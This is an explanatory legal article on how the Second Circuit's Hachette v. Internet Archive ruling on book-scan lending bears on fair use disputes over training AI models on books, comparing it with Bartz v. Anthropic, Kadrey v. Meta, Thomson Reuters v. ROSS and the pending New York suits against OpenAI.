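# How Hachette v. Internet Archive is cited in AI training copyright disputes

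## What the court decided about lending scanned books

*Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024) is a court decision on whether a nonprofit may scan printed books and lend the scans online for free. It came from the Second Circuit, the US federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. On 4 September 2024, three of its judges held that such lending, as the Internet Archive practised it, was not fair use, and so upheld a judgment for four large publishers. Litigants have since cited the decision (the Hachette ruling) in lawsuits over the copying of books to train AI models, as publishers expected. When the case closed in December 2024, their trade body, the Association of American Publishers, called the ruling "broadly impactful to other controversies, including artificial intelligence cases", in a statement that Price reprinted in *Case Over* (2024). How much the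 ruling matters in an AI case depends on the judges' reasons, some of which are tied much more closely than others to the facts of lending.

### Fair use and its four factors

Copyright gives the author of a book several exclusive rights: to copy it, to distribute copies, to display it publicly and to make derivative works from it, meaning adaptations such as a translation, an abridgement or a film. Authors usually assign some of these rights to a publisher. Anyone else who exercises them without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. Fair use, in section 107 of the Copyright Act, is the most flexible of the exceptions. It excuses some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Congress did not define which uses are fair, and instead told courts to consider four factors:

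- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the copier used, in relation to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors case by case, without a formula. The Supreme Court has called market effect the most important factor, and the nature of the work rarely decides the outcome. Purpose and market effect tend to favor the same side, because a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is likely to replace it.

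The current test of purpose comes from the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 Andy Warhol made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, under a licence for a single use in one magazine. He later made 15 more works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the magazine publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. Seven justices held that a new meaning was not enough, because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the licensing was commercial.

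Under *Warhol*, a use is "transformative" to the extent that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original, which is a matter of degree. The difference must be greater than what is needed to make a derivative work, or little would remain of the author's exclusive right to make derivatives. The justices also said that courts must judge the specific use in dispute, because the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. This matters a great deal for scanned books, which can serve readers, search engines or software.

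### The lending programme

The Archive began lending scanned books in 2011. An allied nonprofit bought used books or took them as donations, Archive staff photographed every page, and the paper copies went into shipping containers. Anyone with a free account could borrow ten scans at a time, for up to fourteen days each. The appeals court said the site held 3.2 million scans of copyrighted books (the trial judge had put it at 3.6 million) and that 5.9 million users borrowed about 70,000 a day.

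For most of this time the Archive followed controlled digital lending, under which a library lends no more copies at once than it owns on paper. In 2018 the Archive began counting partner libraries' copies as well. In the trial court decision, *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, Koeltl (2023) explained that if the Archive had one stored copy of *Little House on the Prairie* and three partner libraries each contributed one, four people could borrow the scan at the same time. During the pandemic, from 24 March to 16 June 2020, the Archive ran what it called the National Emergency Library, which let up to 10,000 people borrow the same title at once.

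Hachette, HarperCollins, John Wiley and Penguin Random House sued the Internet Archive on 1 June 2020 over 127 books, including *The Bell Jar* and *Wind Power for Dummies*. All 127 were on sale as ebooks. The publishers also license ebooks to libraries. Many public library licences expire, after two years at Hachette or 26 loans at HarperCollins, and libraries then have to pay again. Judge Koeltl recorded that this licensing brought in about $59 million a year for Penguin alone. In March 2023 he granted the publishers summary judgment, which a court may do without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. On appeal the Archive conceded that the publishers had made a case for infringement and argued only fair use.

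### Why efficient lending was not a new purpose

Judge Robinson, who wrote for the appeals court, held that the scans had the "same exact purpose" as the originals, which was to give people the books to read. Turning a printed book into a digital file changes its format, and the court had said years earlier that recasting a novel as an ebook was a standard example of making a derivative work.

The Archive answered that its case rested on the lending that scans make possible, and that changing the format was only a means to that lending. It relied on older decisions that had favoured technology for delivering content more efficiently. In *Sony* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that taping television programmes at home to watch later was fair use. In *TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit called a service "somewhat transformative" because subscribers could search recorded broadcasts and watch short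 clips, but it still rejected the fair use defence. The judges in *Hachette* thought neither case was closely comparable. Broadcasters had invited Sony's viewers to watch for free, but no publisher had invited anyone to read its books for free from an unlicensed library. The publishers' own ebooks also already offered the conveniences that a scan has over paper.

The court also rejected the Archive's argument that scans allow a new use because, unlike paper books, they let writers of online articles link directly to the source. Following *TVEyes*, the court said that a copy's usefulness for research does not by itself make the copying transformative.

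The Archive also relied on its one-to-one limit, arguing that each scan went only to the one person entitled to borrow the paper copy. The judges said this confused lending a book with making a new version of it, and that storing the paper original did not cancel the copying. They also refused to allow a narrower programme limited to books that the Archive itself owned. The ruling therefore rejects controlled digital lending in its strict form as well as the emergency library, at least for books that are commercially available in electronic form.

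The Second Circuit agreed with the Archive that its use was non-commercial. Koeltl, the trial judge, had found it commercial because the website attracted donations and members, and because the bookseller Better World Books paid the Archive when a reader clicked through and bought a used copy. The appeals court disagreed because the Archive charged nothing, the donation link appeared on nearly every page of its site, and the income from book sales was too loosely connected to the copying. Under Koeltl's reasoning, almost any nonprofit that asks for money would count as commercial. The ruling on this point did not change the result, because the central question under the purpose factor is whether the use is transformative, and a non-commercial motive could not make up for the lack of transformation.

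### Scanning to lend and scanning to search

The court dealt briefly with the nature of the works. The Archive argued that this factor was neutral because the works included both fiction and nonfiction. The judges agreed that copyright does not protect facts, but it does protect the way an author expresses them, including in a beginner's guide to wind power.

The amount copied was a harder question because the same court had twice approved the scanning of entire books. HathiTrust, a repository created by a group of universities in 2008, held more than ten million digitised works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014). The public could search all of them, but the results showed only page numbers and word counts, as the court explained in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014). The court decided *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015),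 usually called Google Books, the following year. Google had scanned more than 20 million books, and its search displayed "snippets" of text, each about an eighth of a page. A search term brought up at most three snippets from a book, repeating the search brought up the same three, and Google permanently blocked one page in ten. Google also used the scans in a tool that charts how often words appear in print over the centuries, an early form of text mining.

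Both searches were fair use. They gave people information about books, a different purpose from reading them, and a search index that left out part of a book could not reliably show what was in it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015), another case summary, notes that the judges accepted "some loss of sales" from the snippets but found them too disjointed and incomplete to replace the book.

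The Hachette ruling leaves the Google Books and HathiTrust decisions in place. The Second Circuit repeated that what matters is how much of a work the copier makes available to the public. Google, HathiTrust and the Archive all copied whole books, but only the Archive lent the copies to readers. The Google Books judges had foreseen such a case, remarking that authors would have a "strong" claim if Google opened its scans to the public. Koeltl made the same distinction, stressing that HathiTrust's database put no new "human-readable copies" into circulation.

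### Market harm without sales figures

Because fair use is a defence, the Archive had to prove that its scans did not compete with the publishers' books, in print or in any other format. A copyright owner may have to identify the markets at stake, but the Second Circuit has never required one to show actual harm. The Archive submitted two expert reports as evidence.

Rasmus Jørgensen reasoned that if the emergency library's free scans had drawn readers away from paid editions, demand for those editions should have risen once the Archive restored its limits in June 2020. Instead, there were fewer library loans of the 127 books through OverDrive, the largest distributor of library ebooks, and Hachette's sales dropped by 21% in print and 29% in ebooks. (The other publishers had produced only annual figures, which were too coarse for the comparison.) The publishers' expert, Jeffrey Prince, objected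 that Jørgensen had no statistical model and had simply compared two moments during a pandemic. The court agreed. Demand for ebooks had surged during the closures and fallen as public places reopened, and in Jørgensen's own graph, loans from OverDrive and from the Archive rose and fell together. A swing of that size could easily have hidden any sales the publishers won back.

Imke Reimers examined Amazon's sales rankings for print editions when the Archive first added a book, when the emergency library opened, and when the Archive withdrew the book because of the lawsuit. She found no statistically significant harm. Withdrawal was associated with worse rankings, although rankings should have improved if lending had hurt sales. The judges gave this evidence even less weight because rankings don't measure revenue, Amazon's method of calculating them is obscure and reportedly open to manipulation,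 and print rankings don't measure sales of ebooks, the product most like a scan.

These are fair criticisms of the reports as proof that lending did no harm, but they don't show that it did. The publishers offered no sales data, and their revenues had been growing. If the publishers had carried the burden of proof, they might well have lost on this factor because they lacked that data.

The court inferred market harm without relying on figures. Libraries customarily pay a licence fee for ebooks, and the Archive had supplied the same books without paying one, so the court counted the lost fees as harm already done. Courts also assess future harm by asking what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant had. The judges saw little reason for readers or libraries to keep paying if complete copies were free to everyone, and they called the resulting harm "self-evident". The Archive's own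 marketing weakened its case, since one presentation to libraries was subtitled "Or, You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" The judges defended reasoning without figures by citing, among other cases, Google Books, where they had found by logic alone that snippets were *not* a substitute. Such an inference can therefore favour either side, and its strength depends on how well the copy substitutes for the book.

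In response, the Archive cited a 2023 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, about a nonprofit that posted technical standards which governments had written into law. The bodies that publish the standards had also argued that few people pay for what they can download free, but the D.C. Circuit counted against them their inability to quantify any loss after fifteen years of posting. The Second Circuit found that the works were different. Unlike novels, standards go out of date as new versions are issued, and the nonprofit posted only the versions that had become law, so anyone who wanted the latest version still had to buy it.

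The judges weighed the public benefit of free access and found that, in the long run, the loss of authors' incentive to write would outweigh it. They cited no data for that forecast, but they had a declaration from the novelist Sandra Cisneros, who compared finding her books on the Archive's site to seeing her stolen possessions in a pawn shop.

### Where the ruling binds

The court found that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers. Its opinion does not mention AI, although the subject had come up peripherally in the case. The International Publishers Association's *Infringement Case Against Internet Archive Comes to an End* recounts an argument by the association and its allies that the Archive's collection was exposed to piracy, "including by AI developers". The publishers had challenged only the lending of whole books, not the Archive's search and text mining.

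The Internet Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case by the deadline of 3 December 2024. The next day, it announced on its blog that it had "decided not to pursue Supreme Court review" (Internet Archive, 2024). That ended the litigation and triggered a payment to the publishers. The sum is undisclosed, but the publishers' trade association said it would "substantially" cover their legal costs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024).

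As a result, the ruling is final but binding only in the Second Circuit, where federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont must follow it. California is in the Ninth Circuit, where the ruling is only persuasive authority, so a judge there may adopt its reasoning, explain why it does not fit, or not mention it. The Second Circuit exercised the same freedom when it considered the Washington decision on technical standards. *Warhol* is a Supreme Court decision, so it binds all of these courts, including the federal court in San Francisco that decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two lawsuits over training AI models on books, in June 2025.

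## Is training a different purpose from lending?

In June 2025, two federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled on whether AI companies may copy whole books to train large language models. William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) on 23 June, and Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) two days later. Both found that the training was fair use. Alsup did not cite the Hachette ruling, although he relied on several older decisions of the same appeals court, including Google Books, HathiTrust and *TVEyes*.

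Chhabria cited Hachette on four points. He took from it that a copyright owner may have to identify the markets at stake, that books are the kind of work copyright exists to protect, and that the amount copied matters less than the amount the public receives. He also addressed the authors' argument, based on the ruling, that a court can infer market harm without sales figures, and explained at length why their case was different. He did not cite the ruling in his analysis of the purpose of the use, the point on which the Archive's defence had failed first. He compared the two purposes only briefly, while discussing market harm, writing that the Archive's lending was basically "mere duplication", whereas Meta's use was highly transformative and had a purpose well beyond that. The rest of the comparison has to come from the two judges' reasons for calling training transformative.

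### What the two companies copied

The *Bartz* plaintiffs were the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, with two companies that market their books. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying print books, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept both sets of files in a permanent "research library", from which engineers chose selections for training.

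Alsup divided this into three uses and ruled on each:

- copying books to train models was fair use;
- scanning purchased books to replace the paper copies was also fair use, for a separate reason;
- keeping pirated copies in a general library was not.

He ordered a trial on the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion later that year.

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors, mostly novelists, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of those books from "shadow libraries", sites that give away books regardless of copyright. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim because the authors had produced no meaningful evidence of harm to their sales. He expected authors with better evidence would often win.

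### From a whole copy to a new purpose

The argument for treating training differently from lending is that copying a whole book for training can serve a purpose other than giving people the book to read. Someone who borrows a scan from the Archive receives the whole text, but someone who uses a language model does not.

Nobody disputes the first step, but the second depends on the evidence in each case. Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. Alsup, by contrast, assumed in the authors' favor that Anthropic's models had memorized their books and could have reproduced them almost verbatim. Software that filtered Claude's output protected Anthropic, as did the authors' decision not to allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Alsup compared the filter to Google's limits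 on snippets and said infringing output would make this a different case.

The second step also leaves out the people inside the company. Hundreds of Anthropic's engineers had access to the library, and some looked through the books, much as the Archive's borrowers did. Alsup avoided this problem by treating the library as a separate use from training, and he declined to rule for Anthropic on any copies that engineers had made from it for purposes other than training.

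Hachette helps AI developers on the third fair use factor, the amount copied, because the Second Circuit measured the copying by what the public could see. Chhabria quoted that test in Meta's favor. Since Llama would not output any meaningful part of the books, he could not see how copying less of each one would have made substitutes less likely. He also found it reasonable to use entire books because a whole book trains a model better than half of one. Alsup quoted the equivalent passage from Google Books and reached the same result.

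Still, the fact that users don't receive the text rules out one purpose without establishing a new one. Chhabria looked for one in how people use Llama, such as editing emails, translating passages and writing code. Several plaintiffs had used language models to find recipes or get tax advice. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, so he had no serious doubt that the purposes differed.

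One objection is that training a model resembles teaching a person, who also learns by reading. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but rejected that conclusion, because no author can charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. In *Kadrey*, law professors supporting the plaintiffs made a similar argument, and Chhabria rejected the comparison. Unlike a person reading a novel, a model learns by guessing a missing word, checking the answer and adjusting, billions or trillions of times. He added that a tool open to everyone can multiply new expression in a way that teaching one student cannot. Both judges found a new purpose despite disagreeing about the comparison, so that finding does not seem to depend on it.

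### Training uses the writing itself

Chhabria noted that Google's book search would have worked just as well if the books had contained gibberish, while a language model needs good prose. Meta had argued that it extracted only statistics about language, and it cited two Ninth Circuit decisions in which game companies copied a console's code to learn how to make compatible products. Chhabria replied that the game companies had wanted only the functional parts of the code, but word order, word choice, grammar and syntax are how people express ideas, so statistics about them are a product of creative expression.

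Alsup accepted similar evidence that Anthropic valued well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well, and that it could have trained models without any books, at greater cost. Both judges counted the nature of the works in the authors' favor, but neither let it decide the case. Chhabria found the Hachette ruling useful on this point, among others.

The Second Circuit had contrasted search engines, which gave people information about books, with the Archive, which gave them the books. Training fits neither description, because it depends on the expression in a book, as reading does, but need not pass that expression on to anyone. Judge Alsup reasoned that Claude's output drew on grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works, and that no single author owns those elements. That explains why the output may not infringe, but it is a less complete defence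 of the copying, since Anthropic had to copy protected expression to obtain the unprotected elements. Training can still have a new purpose, but the decisions on search engines do not settle the matter for AI developers.

### Access and purpose can come apart

A Delaware dispute over legal research also tests the argument. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from judgments. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The finished product showed users passages from judgments, which Thomson Reuters does not own, but no headnotes.

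In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025), the trial judge still rejected ROSS's fair use defence, revising his 2023 opinion. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and had aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

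The same appeals court had found ROSS's purpose too close to the original even though its users received none of the headnotes, but in an earlier case, in April 2026, it found a new purpose where readers received entire works. UpCodes, a for-profit company, published the full text of technical standards that Philadelphia and other places had adopted as law, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* (2026). The standards body compared UpCodes to the Internet Archive. The judges rejected the comparison because the Archive had only the publishers' original purpose, whereas UpCodes had a distinct one, "to disseminate the law", according to *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information*.

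Whether a user sees the text is therefore good evidence of purpose, but a court also has to compare what the finished product does with what the original does. Alsup distinguished Bibas's decision on this basis, because ROSS's system did not generate text and competed with Westlaw at the same task. A general chatbot differs from a novel much more than ROSS differed from Westlaw. A model built to write romance novels would differ less, and Chhabria suggested that training a system designed to produce competing works could be less transformative.

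Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Ross decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Its reach is in dispute. Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) sides with copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. A year after its own defeat, the Internet Archive joined a brief supporting ROSS that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed in the appeal. The appeal concerned only part of the lawsuit, so the decision does not by itself end the case.

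### Scanning a book and shredding it

Alsup's second holding conflicts with the Hachette ruling far more directly than his first. The *Bartz* plaintiffs claimed that digitizing their printed books was itself an infringement. Anthropic answered that scanning was a step towards training. Alsup disagreed because Anthropic also kept the files for other uses, and because each training mix he described included only a fraction of the scanned books.

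He found a narrower justification in the format change. He reasoned that storage is a physical property of "the frame around the work" and that searchability concerns information about the work, so neither belongs to an author's creative contribution. Anthropic had bought every printed copy it scanned and replaced each with one file, and there was no evidence that any file left the company. On those facts, he called the scanning transformative even without the training.

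Chhabria's approach would have made this holding unnecessary for books that a company scans for training. He expressly disagreed with Alsup and thought that a preliminary copy must be judged in light of its ultimate purpose, so scanning for training would be justified to the extent that training is. The conflict with the Hachette ruling arises because Alsup judged the uses separately, which also led him to hold Anthropic's pirated library unlawful.

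Nine months before *Bartz*, the Second Circuit wrote in *Hachette* that "digitizing physical copies of written work is not transformative". It also rejected the idea that removing one copy makes up for creating another, quoting *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), its own decision against an online marketplace for second-hand music files. In that case, the court ruled that "the counterbalancing destruction" of the earlier copies did not excuse unauthorised copying. The *ReDigi* passage fits Anthropic's conduct even more closely than the Archive's, because Anthropic destroyed its paper books, while the Archive put its own into storage.

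The judges also disagreed about derivative works. The Second Circuit considered recasting a novel as an ebook a standard example of one. Alsup thought that a derivative work must add or subtract creative material, and a scan does neither. He noted that the authors had conceded they were suing only over reproduction, not derivative works. The concession makes his remarks less important to the outcome, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The Second Circuit used the publishers' exclusive right to make derivative works to test whether a use was transformative, reasoning that a use that changes a book no more than an ebook does cannot qualify. That reasoning applies whether or not an author brings a derivative-work claim.

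The rulings also differ on whether lost sales of digital copies count as market harm. Alsup assumed that Anthropic would have bought digital copies from the authors if it could not have scanned the used books it had bought. He did not count those lost sales as harm, because copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The Second Circuit defined the market as the works in any format, which would include those sales.

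### Two readings of *Texaco*

Both courts relied on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, an early 1990s case about an oil company whose employees copied scientific articles. Texaco had paid for the copies in its central library, but the courts in that case held that the further copies employees made for their personal files infringed.

Alsup relied on a remark in the case about something Texaco had not done. The trial judge had said that copying an article onto microfilm to save space might have been a persuasive transformative use. On appeal, the Second Circuit said more cautiously that saving space might tilt the purpose factor towards Texaco if that were the dominant aim. The Hachette judges quoted a passage four pages later in the appeal decision, which says that copying "merely transforms the material object" that carries an article. That passage has more weight than the microfilm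 remark because it describes what Texaco actually did. The two are consistent, though, if saving space is a legitimate reason for copying but not a transformative one.

Anthropic kept its scans while the Archive lent them out, which helps reconcile *Bartz* with the Hachette ruling. The Second Circuit framed the question before it as one about scanning books *and* distributing the copies. But in-house use alone has not been enough in that circuit, because Texaco's employees kept their copies inside the company and still infringed. Alsup's holding therefore also depends on the number of copies not rising. That fact alone has not been enough in the Second Circuit either, since one-for-one substitution did not protect ReDigi or the Archive. Anthropic had both facts in its favor, a combination that none of those three decisions addressed.

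A judge in New York would therefore have trouble calling Anthropic's kind of scanning transformative, but could still find it fair, because the Second Circuit has said that transformation is not absolutely necessary for fair use. The defendant would have to win on other grounds, and the lost ebook sales would count against it.

### One novel, four uses

Anthropic bought and scanned *We Were Never Here*, one of Bartz's novels. Suppose that four organisations each buy a used copy. One lends a scan online, another scans the book, shreds it and keeps the file, a third builds a public search index that shows only snippets, and the last trains a chatbot that never reproduces the text. The three decisions have these implications:

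| Use | Hachette ruling | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending the whole scan | Not fair | Not covered; Alsup approved only scans kept in-house | Probably not fair; Chhabria accepted that such lending harms sales |
| Scanning, shredding and keeping the file | Not transformative; fairness without distribution undecided | Fair | Not decided; a scan made for training would share its purpose |
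| Indexing for search | Fair, under the earlier search engine decisions | Fair, on the same decisions | Fair, on the same decisions |
| Training | Not decided; the absence of public access helps the developer | Fair | Fair without evidence of market harm; often unfair with it |

The second organisation's position is the least certain, because its result could depend on where Bartz sued. Alsup's order does not bind other judges, even in California, and a trial judge in New York would have to start from the Hachette ruling. An AI developer facing that judge would do better to scan only the books it trains on and delete the files afterwards. It could then defend the scanning as part of the training, as Chhabria's reasoning allows, without having to argue that a change of format is transformative.

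## When can a court presume harm to book sales?

Authors can still win a fair use case by showing serious harm to their market, even if the court finds that the use has a new purpose. The authors in *Kadrey* had no sales data. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (April 2025), they cited the Hachette ruling to argue that they needed none. The Second Circuit had inferred harm because people have little reason to pay for books they can get free, and the authors asked Judge Chhabria to reason the same way.

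The authors' argument about market harm concerned AI companies more than readers. Meta had downloaded pirated copies when it could have bought the books or paid for a licence to train on them. The authors argued that the market for training licences would collapse if every developer did the same. They said much less about books that people might write with Llama. In a footnote and a short passage, they mentioned an expert's observation that AI-generated "copycat books" were flooding Amazon, but they called Meta's focus on competing works "misplaced".

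Chhabria held that lost training licences did not count as harm, and that a few lost sales to AI developers could not decide the case. The remaining harm to consider was any caused by Llama's users and their readers. He said the Second Circuit was right to infer harm from free lending, but gave two reasons for not inferring it with Llama.

### One inference or five

His first reason came from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a Supreme Court decision about a rap parody of a pop song. The justices said that courts should not infer market harm when a use goes beyond "mere duplication for commercial purposes". Chhabria used this to distinguish Meta's training from the Archive's lending. The quotation fits awkwardly, because the Second Circuit had found the Archive's use non-commercial and inferred harm anyway, while Meta expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten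 years. The distinction therefore depends only on whether the use was mere duplication, not on whether it was commercial.

Chhabria's second reason was that Llama did not give users the books. Neither side's expert could extract more than 50 words and punctuation marks, and the authors' expert reached that limit in only 60% of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to repeating its training data.

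Market dilution remained possible, since a model can help people produce competing books without repeating anyone's text. Chhabria thought it likely that Llama would harm book sales in this way. To presume it, however, he would have had to infer that:

1. people can use Llama, and not just some other language model, to create such books;
2. they will use it to do so;
3. readers will buy the results instead of books by human authors;
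4. readers will buy them instead of the plaintiffs' books in particular;
5. Llama is meaningfully better at creating them because Meta trained it on copyrighted material.

The lending case required only the inference that readers might download a free copy instead of paying for one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps is 80% likely to be true if the steps before it are true. One step alone is then 80% likely, but all five together are only about 33% likely. If evidence made the first two steps certain, the likelihood of all five would rise to about 51%. Chhabria made no such calculation, and the real steps would not be equally likely, but the example shows why authors can gain a lot by proving even part of the chain.

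### Who has to bring evidence

Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California cited the Hachette ruling in accepting that copyright owners may have to identify the relevant markets but need not prove harm. Yet the authors lost because they had no meaningful evidence of dilution, which seems contradictory.

Part of the explanation is procedural. Meta asked for summary judgment and offered expert evidence that Llama had not hurt sales. Following a treatise by the copyright scholar William Patry, Chhabria held that once a defendant offers such evidence, a copyright owner who responds with no empirical evidence should lose on market harm. The authors therefore needed evidence because Meta had presented its own. Chhabria wrote that the issue would have gone to trial if they had offered any evidence of dilution that could support a jury finding in their favor.

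It is less clear that Meta's evidence was strong enough to require a reply. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. The authors said that he had studied eight weeks of sales rankings instead of actual sales, and that he conceded the full effect would not show in that time. The Second Circuit had given such rankings little weight in the Archive's case, which the publishers won without any sales data of their own.

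Chhabria's demand for evidence is thus closer to what the Second Circuit wrote about the burden than to how that court applied it. The Second Circuit could dismiss weak evidence because there was a strong inference against it, and Chhabria saw no inference that strong. But he admitted that Meta had not conclusively ruled out future harm, and that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". A judge in New York, bound by the Hachette ruling, might have refused Meta summary judgment on the same record.

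### Ebook fees and training fees

In *Hachette*, the Second Circuit counted unpaid ebook licence fees as harm. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs quoted the court's statement that a copyright holder may "demand a royalty", and they had plenty of evidence that AI companies were willing to pay one. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. The plaintiffs' brief describes four small book deals that Meta made in 2023 and a 2024 plan to license 10–20% of the text for Llama 4. Meta also estimated that OpenAI was spending more than $230 million a year on licensed data. Meta replied that licensing was impractical because individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights.

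Chhabria considered the dispute irrelevant because he, like Judge Alsup, held that authors have no legal right to control the market for training licences. Both judges thought it would be circular to count unpaid licence fees as harm. Someone who makes fair use of a work never pays for a licence, so the owner could claim harm in every case. Courts therefore disregard these fees when the use is transformative. The Archive's lending was not transformative, so the fees it had not paid counted as harm.

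The Second Circuit also follows this rule. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), it held that a copyright owner could not claim lost fees in a "transformative market". It did count lost fees in *Texaco*, where Texaco's employees copied articles for much the same purpose as the originals and could have used an existing licensing scheme. The Third Circuit's decision against ROSS fits this pattern. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) stresses the role of licensing in that decision, but the court also found that ROSS's purpose was highly similar to Westlaw's.

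Whether training fees count therefore depends largely on how a judge views the purpose of training. The rule on fees treats transformation as a yes-or-no question, but *Warhol* made it a matter of degree, and Chhabria himself wrote that "transformativeness isn't an on-off switch". A judge who found training only slightly transformative would have little guidance on whether to count the fees.

### For and against market dilution

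The two California judges disagreed more sharply about dilution. Alsup assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing books, but he compared this to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well, and he thought the Copyright Act does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

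Chhabria starts from the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve the incentive to create. When a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of one by a human author, the author loses a sale to a substitute. Criticism can also reduce sales, but it doesn't replace the book. Earlier courts had usually compared an original with a single later work, which could take only so many sales, whereas a model can generate millions of works.

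Chhabria expected the effect to vary. AI-generated books probably would not noticeably reduce sales of Agatha Christie's books, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Gardening guides and news articles seemed more vulnerable than many novels. He also required authors to make a difficult comparison, measuring the harm against a world in which language models exist but have not been trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on older, out-of-copyright books might also flood the market, though he expected it to write less well.

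OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a New York court, argues the opposing case. It says that copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas, facts and style free for others to use. A new book that copies no protected expression is therefore ordinary competition, and the sales it takes from other books are not a harm that copyright law recognizes, however many there are. Patry, whose treatise Chhabria had followed on the burden of proof, has called the dilution theory "nuts".

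OpenAI relies on two earlier Second Circuit decisions. In Google Books, the court accepted that a snippet might cost an author a sale by supplying a historical fact, but it disregarded the loss because copyright does not protect facts. In HathiTrust, the court wrote that economic harm from a transformative use "does not count", because such a use by definition does not substitute for the original.

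The comparison with Google Books is weaker than it looks, because snippets reduce sales by giving away unprotected facts, whereas a model's ability to write a saleable novel comes partly from the protected expression in its training data. The statute also requires courts to consider the effect of "the use", which here is the copying for training, and does not specify that the harm must come from infringing output.

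The HathiTrust sentence is a more serious obstacle in New York. Taken literally, it would end the argument as soon as a judge found training transformative. But the court was describing a search index that could not produce rival books. Since *Warhol*, a use can also be partly transformative and still partly replace the original, so it is harder to rule out substitution by definition. OpenAI still has more precedent on its side. Chhabria proposed counting a kind of harm that had not decided earlier cases, and his remarks on it were unnecessary to the result because Meta won.

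The Hachette ruling does not resolve the disagreement, because the Archive offered exact copies and the judges did not need to consider indirect competition. Authors can borrow the court's method of asking what would happen if everyone copied in the same way and considering the long-term incentive to write, but not its conclusion that the harm is self-evident.

### The New York cases

Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in the Southern District of New York, where the Hachette ruling binds him. The plaintiffs include well-known authors, the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In early September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says the AI industry's business models and publishers' control over their content are at stake.

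OpenAI cites the Hachette ruling for two points. It uses the Archive as an example of a technology that merely republished books, since borrowers could read them "in full, for free". It also cites the ruling to argue that a copyright owner "bears at least an initial burden" to identify a legally recognised market that the use has harmed. This overstates the ruling. The Second Circuit wrote that an owner *may* bear some burden of identifying the relevant markets, which is easier than identifying a market that has been harmed. OpenAI does not cite the ruling in its own argument on market harm.

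The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Hachette* throughout and asks Judge Stein to assess each act of copying separately, beginning with OpenAI's downloads from Library Genesis, a pirate library. If he does, the downloads will resemble the lending in *Hachette* more closely than training does, because someone who takes a complete book for free has no need to buy it. But the lost sales are few, perhaps one copy of each title per developer. OpenAI argues that a single lost sale is not significant harm, that it might have obtained the books from libraries, and that the downloads were part of training.

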